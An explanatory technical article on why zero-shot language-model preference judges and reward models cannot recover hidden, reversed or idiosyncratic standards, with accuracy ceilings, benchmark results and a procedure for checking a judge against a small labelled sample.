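# Distribution shifts where zero-shot preference judgment must fail

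## Zero-shot preference judgment and where a model's defaults come from

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Such a model can write a response to a request, and it can also compare two responses and pick the better one. Researchers and companies use these comparisons, which once required human raters, to rank chatbots and to produce training signals for new models. A comparison is *zero-shot* when the model gets no labelled examples of the task, either in its prompt or in training. A *zero-shot judge* is a language model that compares responses under that condition.

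A zero-shot judge has no examples to use, so it relies on its *default preferences*, which are what it favours when nothing in the prompt or in task-specific training indicates otherwise. This works for most everyday requests because the defaults agree with what most people would call a better answer. Every task has a *standard*, a stated or unstated rule that makes one response the right choice. But on some tasks, the defaults don't include the standard or directly contradict it. A judge on such a task goes wrong because it lacks information, and greater capability provably cannot make up for that.

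### Comparisons, accuracy and reward models

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response is better by the standard. For example, a prompt might ask for a birthday message to a colleague. One response is two dry lines and the other is a warm paragraph. The person who will sign the card picks the dry one, so the label marks it as preferred.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice matches the label. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) gives the usual formula for $N$ pairs:

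$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the judge's choice on pair $i$, $y_i$ is the label, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50%, so the choices of a judge that scores 15% track the standard quite well, but in reverse.

Language models also tend to favour a response because of its place in the prompt, which is called position bias. The common precaution is to judge every pair twice with the order swapped. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which compares legal answers, both average the two passes. A model that always picks the first response then scores exactly 50%, which is chance accuracy.

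A *reward model* is a model trained on labelled comparisons to score responses. Developers rarely build one from nothing. They typically start, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) explains, from an existing language model. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, took the model LLaMA-30B, removed the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next word, and replaced it with a new layer that outputs a single score. The difference between two scores then gives a probability that response $A$ beats response $B$ on prompt $x$:

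$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any difference into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of three points 95%. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels probable, which means minimising

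$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the model scores the winner one point higher, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if it scores the winner one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a single score means little until there is another to set beside it. Nor does the formula contain any reason for the label. If the winners in the training set happen to be accurate, polite and long, then accuracy, politeness and length all lower the loss, and nothing in the procedure picks out the one that the raters cared about.

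### Two procedures called zero-shot

"Zero-shot" judgment covers two quite different procedures, and a good deal of the older evidence comes from one that few people would now choose.

That older procedure, the *likelihood rule*, never asks the model for a judgment at all. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the text before it. Clymer and colleagues used these probabilities as the zero-shot baseline in their testbed. For a response $r$ to a prompt $x$, they took the average log-probability per token,

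$$L(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t \in r}\log p(t \mid x)$$

and counted the response with the higher average as the model's choice. (Papers often describe the same rule as picking the response with lower *perplexity*.) A response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 gets an average of −0.69. One with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 gets −1.20 and loses, although it opens with the likelier word. What the rule measures is how expected a response is.

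Averaging the log-probability over tokens matters because every extra token lowers the total, which gives short responses an advantage unrelated to their content. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models assign a higher likelihood to the preferred response. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four chat models did so 53% or 54% of the time with averaging and between 40% and 42% without it. Most of the models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets, even though developers had already tuned them on preference data.

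The current procedure uses a *prompted judge*, an instruction-tuned model that is given the request and both responses in a prompt and asked which response is better. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. *RightDiff* (2026) reserves the term for off-the-shelf models with no task-specific training, which excludes reward models, including the newer kind that writes out a judgment before choosing. According to *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, an off-the-shelf judge has the abilities of the strongest models without the data and computing that training requires, but a reward model trained on enough examples from the task can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

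Prompted judges do well on ordinary questions of quality. *SESSE* (2026) tested several on 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench, a standard set covering chat, safety and reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by then an older Google model, picked the response labelled as better in about 94% of pairs. The much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B did so in about 69%.

That 94% can't be compared fairly with Chen and colleagues' figures, because the pairs and the generation of models both differ. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It used the same model to score the same responses in two ways, by the probability the model assigned to each response and by how strongly the model answered yes when asked whether the response was correct. For a given prompt, its measure, AUROC, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct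 response gets the higher score, so 50% is again chance.

| Task | Model | Likelihood | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | Gemma-2-9b | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| Python programming (HumanEval) | Gemma-4-31b | 65.7% | 90.8% |
| Naming members of a category | Gemma-2-9b | 66.9% | 94.9% |

Part of the explanation is that likelihood favors common phrases. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both answer the same medical question correctly, and a model can accept both when asked, but it will assign the common phrase a much higher probability. When Rodriguez and colleagues subtracted each response's log-probability without the prompt, the likelihood score on the instruction-following task rose from 57.5% to 81.0%, slightly above the score from asking the model. On the other two tasks, the same correction closed well under half of the gap between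 the two methods.

The exact sizes of the gap should be treated with caution because Rodriguez and colleagues used total rather than average log-probability, asked about one response at a time, and chose tasks on which asking works better. Still, the gap is wide enough that a result from the likelihood rule cannot substitute for a result from a prompted judge. If a 2023 model scored below chance on a task under the likelihood rule, the correct responses were unusual as text. A new test would be needed to find out whether a current model, asked directly, would also choose wrongly. Clymer and colleagues warn that their findings on reward models may not extend to generative ones.

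### Where the defaults come from

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict what people are likely to write. Instruction tuning and preference tuning then change those predictions. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) gives a small example. When prompted to name the greatest thing ever in one word, base versions of Google's Gemma models ranked "God," "Pizza" and "Chocolate" near the top. None of the three ranked near the top in the instruction-tuned versions or in the reward models the paper examined.

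So later training does change defaults, but it is harder to say how much of the pretraining survives. The best evidence comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, January 2026), a study by some of the same researchers that followed up an oddity in the 2025 work. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring answers for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

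That finding comes from an exhaustive token search. The researchers give the reward model a question with a one-word answer, score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the results. Because they score every token instead of sampling, the search covers every possible one-token answer. To turn such rankings into a measurement, Christian and colleagues took lists of words that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of value: *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals ("success," "freedom"), and *communion*, relationships with others ("love," "friends"). They then used ten leading reward models to score the nouns on those lists as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

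Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern flipped for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to favor certain words. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43) and relative, since both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. The averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, and 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

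Christian and colleagues then looked for the source. The probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the same words showed the same split, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained ones, before any preference data had touched them. The researchers also used a piece of mathematics from preference tuning, by which the difference between any two language models amounts to a reward:

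$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities the two models give to answer $y$, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. $r_{1\to2}$ can be read as the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. When the log-ratio was weighted so that tokens neither model would ever produce dropped out, "Freedom" had the highest reward for turning Gemma into Llama among about 85,000 shared tokens. "Love" came second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

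To test whether more preference data would remove this gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and stayed open. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons in their runs to mitigate the difference. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and its gap to Llama did not close with that many comparisons either. In another developer's reward models, a large difference remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that developer had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

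The study tested one-word answers, and the models trained for it were small. Its comparisons were general preference data, not collected to settle the merits of freedom and love, so the figure of 100,000 can't be used to estimate how many labels a direct correction would need. The study does show that two models trained on the same human choices can still disagree systematically because they started from different base models. A zero-shot judge has usually had general preference tuning too, but no labels from the task it is judging. If the task depends on something that tuning never settled, the choice of base model may well determine the judgment.

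### When the standard changes

A *distribution shift* occurs when a model is given examples that differ systematically from those it was trained on. A judge's *source data* are the examples it was trained on, and its *target task* is the different task it is then used for. In Clymer and colleagues' experiments, a method may learn only from the source data and is scored on its accuracy on the target task. A zero-shot judge's source is all of its earlier training rather than a specific source dataset, and any task can be its target.

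Many distribution shifts change the subject but not the standard for judging answers. A reward model that has learned to judge answers about programming may also do well on American history, because in both subjects a good answer is correct and addresses the question. The shifts that make a zero-shot judge fail change the standard, and they can do so even when the subject is familiar.

Sometimes the standard is an *idiosyncratic preference*, which is held by one person or a small group and can't be predicted from general ideas of quality. For example, if a child wants whichever bedtime story has a boat in it, a judge who knows everything about plot may still have no reason to check for a boat.

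Other tasks have a *reversed convention*, under which the response usually called better is the wrong choice. For example, a teacher choosing the wrong answers for a multiple-choice test will prefer a plausible false statement to a true one. A judge that reliably favours true statements will therefore get these comparisons wrong.

A *specialist standard* is one that trained practitioners use and that differs from what lay readers or general models favour. For example, a contract drafter repeats "the Vehicle" throughout, because switching to "the car" could suggest a second car. Most readers would think a version with more varied wording was better written, and a model judge with the same taste would recommend the riskier contract.

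## Why a judge cannot recover a standard it was never given

### The poems about the sun

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) imagined a reader who loves poems about the sun. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". The imagined reader always preferred the poem with that word. The judging model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, was told only to judge which poem was better.

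Wen and colleagues tested a method that searches, without human labels, for a set of labels the model can predict from one another. On common misconceptions and school mathematics, it did as well as training on the correct labels. On the poems it did no better than guessing, which they expected because they had designed the task to be impossible.

A one-line program that looks for the word "sun" would score 100%, so the task is not difficult in the usual sense. Searching for consistent labels doesn't help, because too many sets of labels are consistent. A rule that the sun poem always wins is as consistent as a rule that it always loses, or that the longer poem wins. In a shorter post about the method, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers accept that people still have to supply something like a task description.

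Suppose a second reader can't stand the sun and always wants the other poem. Both readers give the judge the same pairs and the same instruction, so a judge that always answers the same input the same way gives them identical answers. Each answer is right for one reader and wrong for the other, so a judge that scores 80% for the first scores 20% for the second, and any judge averages 50% across the two.

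A zero-shot judge *must* fail in the sense that it can't do well for both readers, because nothing in its input indicates which one it is working for. It may do well for one of them if its default preferences happen to favor sunny poems.

### A ceiling on accuracy

The same reasoning works when the possible standards are not evenly balanced. Take a pair $x$ of responses A and B, and let $p(x)$ be the share of possible standards under which A wins. A judge that is blind to the standard has to choose before it knows which standard applies. If it picks A, it is right with probability $p(x)$, and if it picks B, with probability $1-p(x)$. Choosing at random between the two gives something in between. So the best it can do on that pair is the larger of the two numbers, and over many pairs

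$$\text{Acc} \le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\big(p(x),\, 1-p(x)\big)\big]$$

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game. In the first version, the player picks a response before a randomly drawn user reveals which one they prefer. In the second, the player learns who the user is before picking. The expected score is never lower in the second version, and it is higher whenever knowing the user would change the choice.

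Suppose 70% of a recipe site's users want measurements in cups and 30% want grams. Two banana bread recipes differ only in their units, and the request doesn't mention units. A judge could follow several strategies:

| Strategy | Cup users | Gram users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick cups | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Pick cups 70% of the time, at random | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
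| Find out who is asking, then pick | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A blind judge gets the best overall score it can by following the majority, which means being wrong for every gram user every time. Spreading the errors more fairly lowers accuracy. Barreto and colleagues make the same point with a 51–49 split, where the majority rule leaves 49% of users dissatisfied all the time and random picking leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

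A good average accuracy can hide this. Suppose that half of the recipe pairs differ only in units, and in the other half one recipe leaves out the oven temperature, which bothers everyone. The ceiling is then 85%. A judge that reaches it has 100% accuracy for cup users but only chance accuracy, 50%, for gram users.

The formula doesn't depend on any property of the judge, such as its size, training or time spent reasoning, so it applies equally to a human expert who doesn't know the standard. Users can also be inconsistent, which lowers the ceiling further. If each user picks their usual units only 90% of the time, the blind ceiling in the 70–30 example falls from 70% to 66%, and even a judge that knows each user's usual units can't average more than 90%.

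Even on ordinary preference data, a judge's accuracy may be limited. According to Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, two human annotators may agree on as few as about 65% of comparisons. If annotators are drawn at random, a blind judge's maximum accuracy against a single annotator is then between 65% and 77%. The lower value applies if people agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the higher one if they divide to the same degree on every pair. Some of that disagreement is carelessness, which also limits accuracy because a judge can't predict it.

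Training on pooled preferences doesn't raise the limit on how well a judge can do, since a reward model that can't tell users apart learns their average opinion. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such a model can't even distinguish full agreement from an even split. That seems too strong, because unanimous labels push two scores far apart, while an even split keeps them close together. But the scores can't distinguish a pair of responses that firmly divides people from a pair nobody cares about. Both produce a gap near zero, and asking who the user is would help only in the first case.

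### A benchmark with a random standard

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata's benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (*APM*, 2026), draws a standard at random and keeps it hidden. The experimenter doesn't choose the standard, which answers the possible objection that the poem task proves little because its rule is so odd. They also prove what a model with no information about the standard will score.

Ordinary evaluation is bad at measuring whether chatbots adapt their style to individual users. In one check, Qwen-3.5-27B was told to write as if it knew the user well, but was given no information about any user. This instruction raised a model judge's average personalization rating from 1.90 to 8.89 on a ten-point scale.

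The benchmark starts with ten traits that can show in a person's messages to a chatbot, among them verbose, enthusiastic, anxious and tech-savvy. A list of numbers $\mathbf{a}_u$ describes user $u$, with +1 for a trait, −1 for its opposite and 0 if the trait plays no part. By default, each user has only one active trait. A language model then rewrites ordinary requests in that user's style, and these become the user's conversation history.

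A separate list contains ten principles that a response can follow or avoid, such as being persuasive, elaborate, casual or gentle. A matrix $\mathbf{C}$, with a row for each principle and a column for each trait, turns traits into preferences:

$$\mathbf{p}_u = \mathbf{C}\,\mathbf{a}_u$$

A positive entry in $\mathbf{p}_u$ means the user wants responses to follow that principle, and a negative entry means the user wants them to avoid it. By default, $\mathbf{C}$ links each trait to exactly one principle, with a random sign. In one draw, enthusiastic users want persuasive responses, while in another they might want responses that avoid being gentle. The main results average over ten such draws.

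To score a response $y$, a model judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly it follows each principle $j$. The reward weights these ratings $\mathcal{J}_j(y)$ by the user's preferences:

$$r = \sum_{j} \mathbf{p}_{u,j}\,\mathcal{J}_j(y) = \sum_{j,i} \mathbf{C}_{ji}\,\mathbf{a}_{u,i}\,\mathcal{J}_j(y)$$

If an enthusiastic user wants persuasion and the response scores 8 on persuasion, the reward is 8. The same response would have received a reward of −8 if the draw had given that entry the opposite sign.

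The theorem concerns a policy, meaning a model that writes responses, that ignores the user's history. Let $y_0$ be its response to request $x$. Spohn and colleagues make two assumptions:

1. Every entry of the matrix averages zero over the random draws, $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{C}_{ji}] = 0$.
2. The matrix is independent of the user's traits, the request and the response, $(\mathbf{a}_u, x, y_0)$.

The policy's expected reward is then exactly zero, whatever biases the judge has. The proof takes one line:

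$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j,i}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{C}_{ji}\,\mathbf{a}_{u,i}\,\mathcal{J}_j(y_0)\big] = \sum_{j,i}\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{C}_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}_{u,i}\,\mathcal{J}_j(y_0)\big] = 0$$

Under independence, the expectation is the product of two factors, and the first is always zero. A judge's bias toward long or polished responses changes only the second factor, so the expectation is still zero.

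An average reward of zero doesn't guarantee that a response wins half of its comparisons, since one large loss can cancel many small wins. To guarantee an even win rate, Spohn and colleagues need a stronger symmetry, in which a set of preferences and its exact opposite are equally likely for any given traits. Two responses written without knowledge of $\mathbf{C}$ then each win 50% of the time, counting ties as half. In the notation above, $p(x)$ is one half on every pair, so a judge choosing between the responses would have a pairwise accuracy of 50%. The measured baselines were close to that. Across users, non-personalized responses had 1.01 wins for every loss with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.04 with Qwen-3.5-27B.

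The proof covers more than the theorem states, because it only requires the response to be independent of the matrix, not of the user. A model could read the history, correctly infer that the user is enthusiastic, and still earn zero on average, because the user's requests contain no information about what enthusiastic people want in this particular draw. Only feedback can provide that information, and the methods that beat the baseline had learned from the scores of simulated training users. A detailed description of a person may therefore be useless to a zero-shot judge that doesn't know how the description relates to the person's preferences.

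The first assumption is the least realistic. Someone who writes long, careful messages may like long, careful answers, and a model's guesses about such links help make its defaults useful. The random signs are meant to remove that advantage. The zero is an average over draws, so in any single draw the model's usual style may suit or annoy most users. The users and their histories are synthetic, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often real preferences are this arbitrary.

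### Absent, overridden or too difficult

A judge can score badly on a task for reasons that have nothing to do with missing information. Pitis and colleagues derive an inequality that helps to separate the possibilities. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true margin between two responses in context $c$, which includes whatever the user wants. Let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the judge's margin when it knows that context, and $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$ its margin in the context $\hat c$ that it assumes instead. The judge's total error is then at most

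$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

The first term is the error the judge would make even if it knew the standard. The second comes from assuming the wrong standard. Suppose a gram user values the gram recipe 2 points above the other. A judge told about grams would put it 1.5 points ahead, but a judge that assumes cups puts it 1 point behind. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from poor judging and 2.5 from the wrong assumption. A better judge can shrink the first part to zero, but the second part then equals the real difference between the two standards, which better judging cannot reduce.

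A judge will inevitably fail on some standards when the input doesn't include the standard. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which each pair of responses comes with two criteria that favor opposite responses. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response wins if the essay should use nutritional facts and history, and the second wins if it should discuss the economics. Without the criterion, all nine models they tested scored between 49% and 52%. With it, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 50% to 90% and the larger instruction-tuned Llama 3 from 52% to 93%, which shows that these two models were already able to judge most of the pairs and had lacked only the criterion.

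A standard can also be partly absent when the prompt includes a rubric, a written list of criteria to score. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two answers to a question about getting to a university campus. One lists two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other briefly recommends a single option. Each meets two of the rubric's four criteria. Under one set of weights the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and under another it loses by the same margin. The rubric permits both sets, so it doesn't determine a winner. In 29.8% of 400 such conflicts, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the trade-off it had assumed.

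Even complete rules don't fully specify a standard if people read the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues applied a fixed rule to human ratings from the MultiPref dataset. Under this rule, a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The result contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when computed from that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when computed from the average scores of other raters. The test didn't involve a language model, so the whole increase came from using other people's readings of the same criteria.

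**The standard is present, but the judge's defaults override it.** This is a failure to follow instructions, and a different model or prompt may avoid it. Pitis and colleagues told judges that they were looking for bad examples and should give poor responses the higher ratings. On the Preference Bench dataset, the small instruction-tuned Llama 3 agreed with the original labels 88.3% of the time without this instruction and 86.5% with it. The model could clearly recognise the better response, so lack of skill can't explain the result. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 85% to 31%, so it mostly followed the instruction.

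Pan and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a stricter setting. They told six open-weight judges which response won on each criterion, instructed them to call the pair undecided if the criteria conflicted, and banned majority voting. With reasoning switched off, the judges handled every pair without a conflict correctly, yet named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a judge chose the same response after the order was swapped, that response had won more criteria, as the banned majority vote would dictate. With reasoning switched on, three models disobeyed only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't reveal which of two permitted weightings the user has in mind.

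Methods that avoid target labels can be overridden in a similar way. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) used statements labeled for both political leaning and factual correctness. When the prompt asked about correctness, all but one of the methods compared produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than correctness.

**A judge can have the standard but lack the skill to apply it.** In a second condition, Pan and colleagues gave the same six open-weight judges the actual responses to simple tasks, such as comparing 66 with 11, and had them work out which criteria each response met. On pairs with a clear winner, accuracy dropped from 100% to between 45% and 75%. The rule was the same, so the added difficulty came from working out which criteria the text met.

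Some evidence doesn't fit neatly under one of these headings. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criterion in medical rubrics and left the response unchanged, so the correct verdict also reversed. The judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses by one model and 32.2% for another. It may have disregarded the reversed rubrics, but it may also have been unable to apply the rubric in either direction. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the original rubric and replaced a response that met it with one that violated it, the verdict changed in just 37.7% of cases. Some of the failures could also come from errors in the reversed rubrics and test responses, which another language model wrote.

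### What defeats the argument

The ceiling applies to a judge that has no information about the standard, but real requests often contain some. Suppose that 80% of the recipe site's gram users write in British spelling, and 20% of its cup users do. Among users who write "flavour", gram users are now the majority, at 63%. A judge that picks grams for them and cups for everyone else is right 80% of the time, up from 70%, and is equally accurate for gram users and cup users. This judge is still zero-shot, because it has seen no labelled examples. The formula still holds, but it needs a separate $p(x)$ for each kind of request.

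A clue raises accuracy only if the judge can interpret it. British spelling helps a model predict that a user prefers grams because it has learned from its training data which countries cook in grams. In Arbitrary Preference Mapping, a user's enthusiasm is just as visible, but its link to a preference is random. Models can also fail to use direct evidence. Barreto and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten choices by a synthetic user who liked or disliked features such as length and the number of adverbs. Both models, which are now old, predicted the user's other choices at about chance. A reward model built for this task reached around 70% with the same ten examples, though it had also learned beforehand from the choices of many other users.

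The argument also does not apply if the hidden standard agrees with the judge's default idea of quality. The criteria in Preference Bench mostly favour responses that are good in general, so GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without seeing them and 86.0% with them. A missing standard is a problem when it is independent of ordinary ideas of quality or opposed to them.

One judge can be in all of these positions at once. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label one test set from each user's perspective. Without the profiles, their own reward model agreed with the second user 78% of the time and with the first 65%. Agreement was close to chance for the fifth user, at 53%, and well below chance for the fourth and third, at 37% and 31%. The average was 53%. With the profiles, agreement rose to 82% for the third user and 80% for the fourth. Testing the judge only on the second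 user's labels would not have revealed the problem with the third.

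## Checking a target task with a small labelled sample

A judge that does well on a benchmark, or for one user, may still fail on a particular target task. The way to find out is to label a sample of pairs from that task and compare the judge's choices with the labels. One or two hundred pairs are often enough. The judge's score is hard to interpret on its own, though, because careless labels or a very difficult task can also pull it down to 50%. The full check therefore has five steps:

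1. Decide whose verdict counts.
2. Ask that person or group to label a random sample of pairs, with the order of the responses balanced.
3. Ask them to label some of the pairs again later, to measure how consistent they are.
4. Run the judge on the same pairs, with everything that the real prompt would contain.
5. Train the model on target labels and test it on other pairs from the task. The result is the *target-tuned ceiling*, an estimate of what the model is able to judge.

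### Collecting the labels

Suppose a museum wants a model to choose between drafts of its exhibit texts. The curator and most visitors may prefer different drafts, so the museum has to decide whose choice is right before collecting labels. If it hires online raters because they are cheap, it will learn how well the model matches those raters, but not necessarily how well it matches the curator or visitors.

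*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, relied on each user's own verdict. The 87 participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on the participant's stored memories.

When the judgment of a whole group matters, researchers often merge several ratings into one "gold" label per item. But if the raters disagree on principle, there may be no single right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that existing validation methods can then select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the one an alternative method would select. Keeping each rater's labels separate is safer.

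*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends labelling a random sample of items and adjusting the judge's prompt on separate data. A prompt chosen as the best of several on the labelled sample will score well there partly by luck. For example, if five judges each guess at random on 100 pairs, the best will score about 56% on average.

Balancing the order of the responses guards against position bias, which can be large. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. A judge that reverses its verdict on a pair is right in only one of the two orders, so it scores 50% on that pair. A judge that reverses 53% of its verdicts can therefore average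 at most 73.5%, even if it gets every other pair right. People have position bias too, so raters should also see the responses in random order.

For the repeat labels, the same rater judges the same pair twice, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls self-consistency monitoring. Differences between people therefore can't explain a changed answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw the repeated pairs after a substantial delay and in reversed order. They also saw some pairs of identical responses, included to catch inattentive raters. Changed answers are common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found systematic inconsistencies within annotators in two widely used preference datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

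Ten participants in the memory study came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response 68% of the time. This was 74% for pairs where they had originally called one response much better and 59% where they had called one slightly better, so the researchers tested judges only on the strong preferences.

Like agreement between two annotators, the repeat rate gives only a range for the highest accuracy a judge can reach. With a repeat rate of 68%, the limit is 68% if all the changed answers come from pairs on which people choose at random. It is 80% if people pick the response they prefer 80% of the time on every pair, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. For the strong preferences, the limit is between 74% and 85%.

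### How many pairs to label

The number of pairs depends on how small a departure from 50% the check has to detect. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for a two-sided test. When the comparison is with guessing, it becomes

$$N \ge \left(\frac{0.5\,a + b\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy to tell apart from 50%. The number $a$ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when the judge is only guessing, and $b$ depends on the power, which is the chance of noticing a real difference. With the conventional values of 5% and 80%, $a$ is 1.96 and $b$ is 0.84. To tell 60% from 50%,

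$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times 0.49}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

NIST also gives a correction for the fact that counts come in whole numbers, which adds $1/|p-0.5|$, or ten pairs in this case.

| True accuracy | Pairs needed | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% | 783 | 803 |
| 60% or 40% | 194 | 204 |
| 70% or 30% | 47 | 52 |
| 80% or 20% | 20 | 23 |

A strongly reversed convention shows up within a few dozen pairs. A judge that is only slightly better than guessing takes hundreds.

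With 100 pairs, the margin of error near 50% is about 10 points. If the judge gets 50 of 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 40% to 60%, so the result doesn't establish that the judge is guessing.

The textbook 95% interval is also slightly too narrow for samples of this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The textbook formula fails when a judge gets everything right. For 20 correct out of 20, it gives 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, gives 84% to 100%.

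All of these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs labelled by the same person usually aren't. Suppose 20 people label ten pairs each, and the judge's successes on any two pairs from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average is then $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times what it would be with independent pairs, so the 200 pairs give about as much information as 105 independent ones. Using more raters with fewer pairs each would help, unless only one person's verdict counts.

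### Running the judge and estimating the ceiling

In the test, the judge should get the same information it would get in real use, such as instructions, user profiles and earlier messages. If the museum's real prompt will include a style guide, a test without it will overstate the judge's errors. The test should also leave out the curator's unwritten preferences if the real prompt won't include them.

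In the memory study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given the query, the user's memories and both answers, and it agreed with users on 58.1% of the 291 pairs with a strong preference. A rule that always picked the answer written without memories would have scored 55.0%. The 95% interval around the judge's score runs from about 52% to 64%, so the judge may have been no better than that rule. When the researchers combined its verdicts from both answer orders, it chose the answer with memories 67% of the time, while users did so 45% of the time.

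The last step is to train a model and test it on different pairs, since it can memorise the ones it trains on. With few labels, the usual solution is cross-validation, which means splitting the data into, say, five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, then repeating until each part has been the test set.

How to split the data depends on what the check is meant to test. The memory study put all of each participant's pairs in either the training set or the test set. A language model scored the pairs on about a dozen features, such as length and unwarranted assumptions about the user, and a simple statistical model learned from the participants' choices how much weight to give each feature. The statistical model reached 72.8% on people whose choices it had never seen, so much of what it learned must be common to many users. If a model did well only after training on the same person's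 choices, that would suggest the preference is specific to that person.

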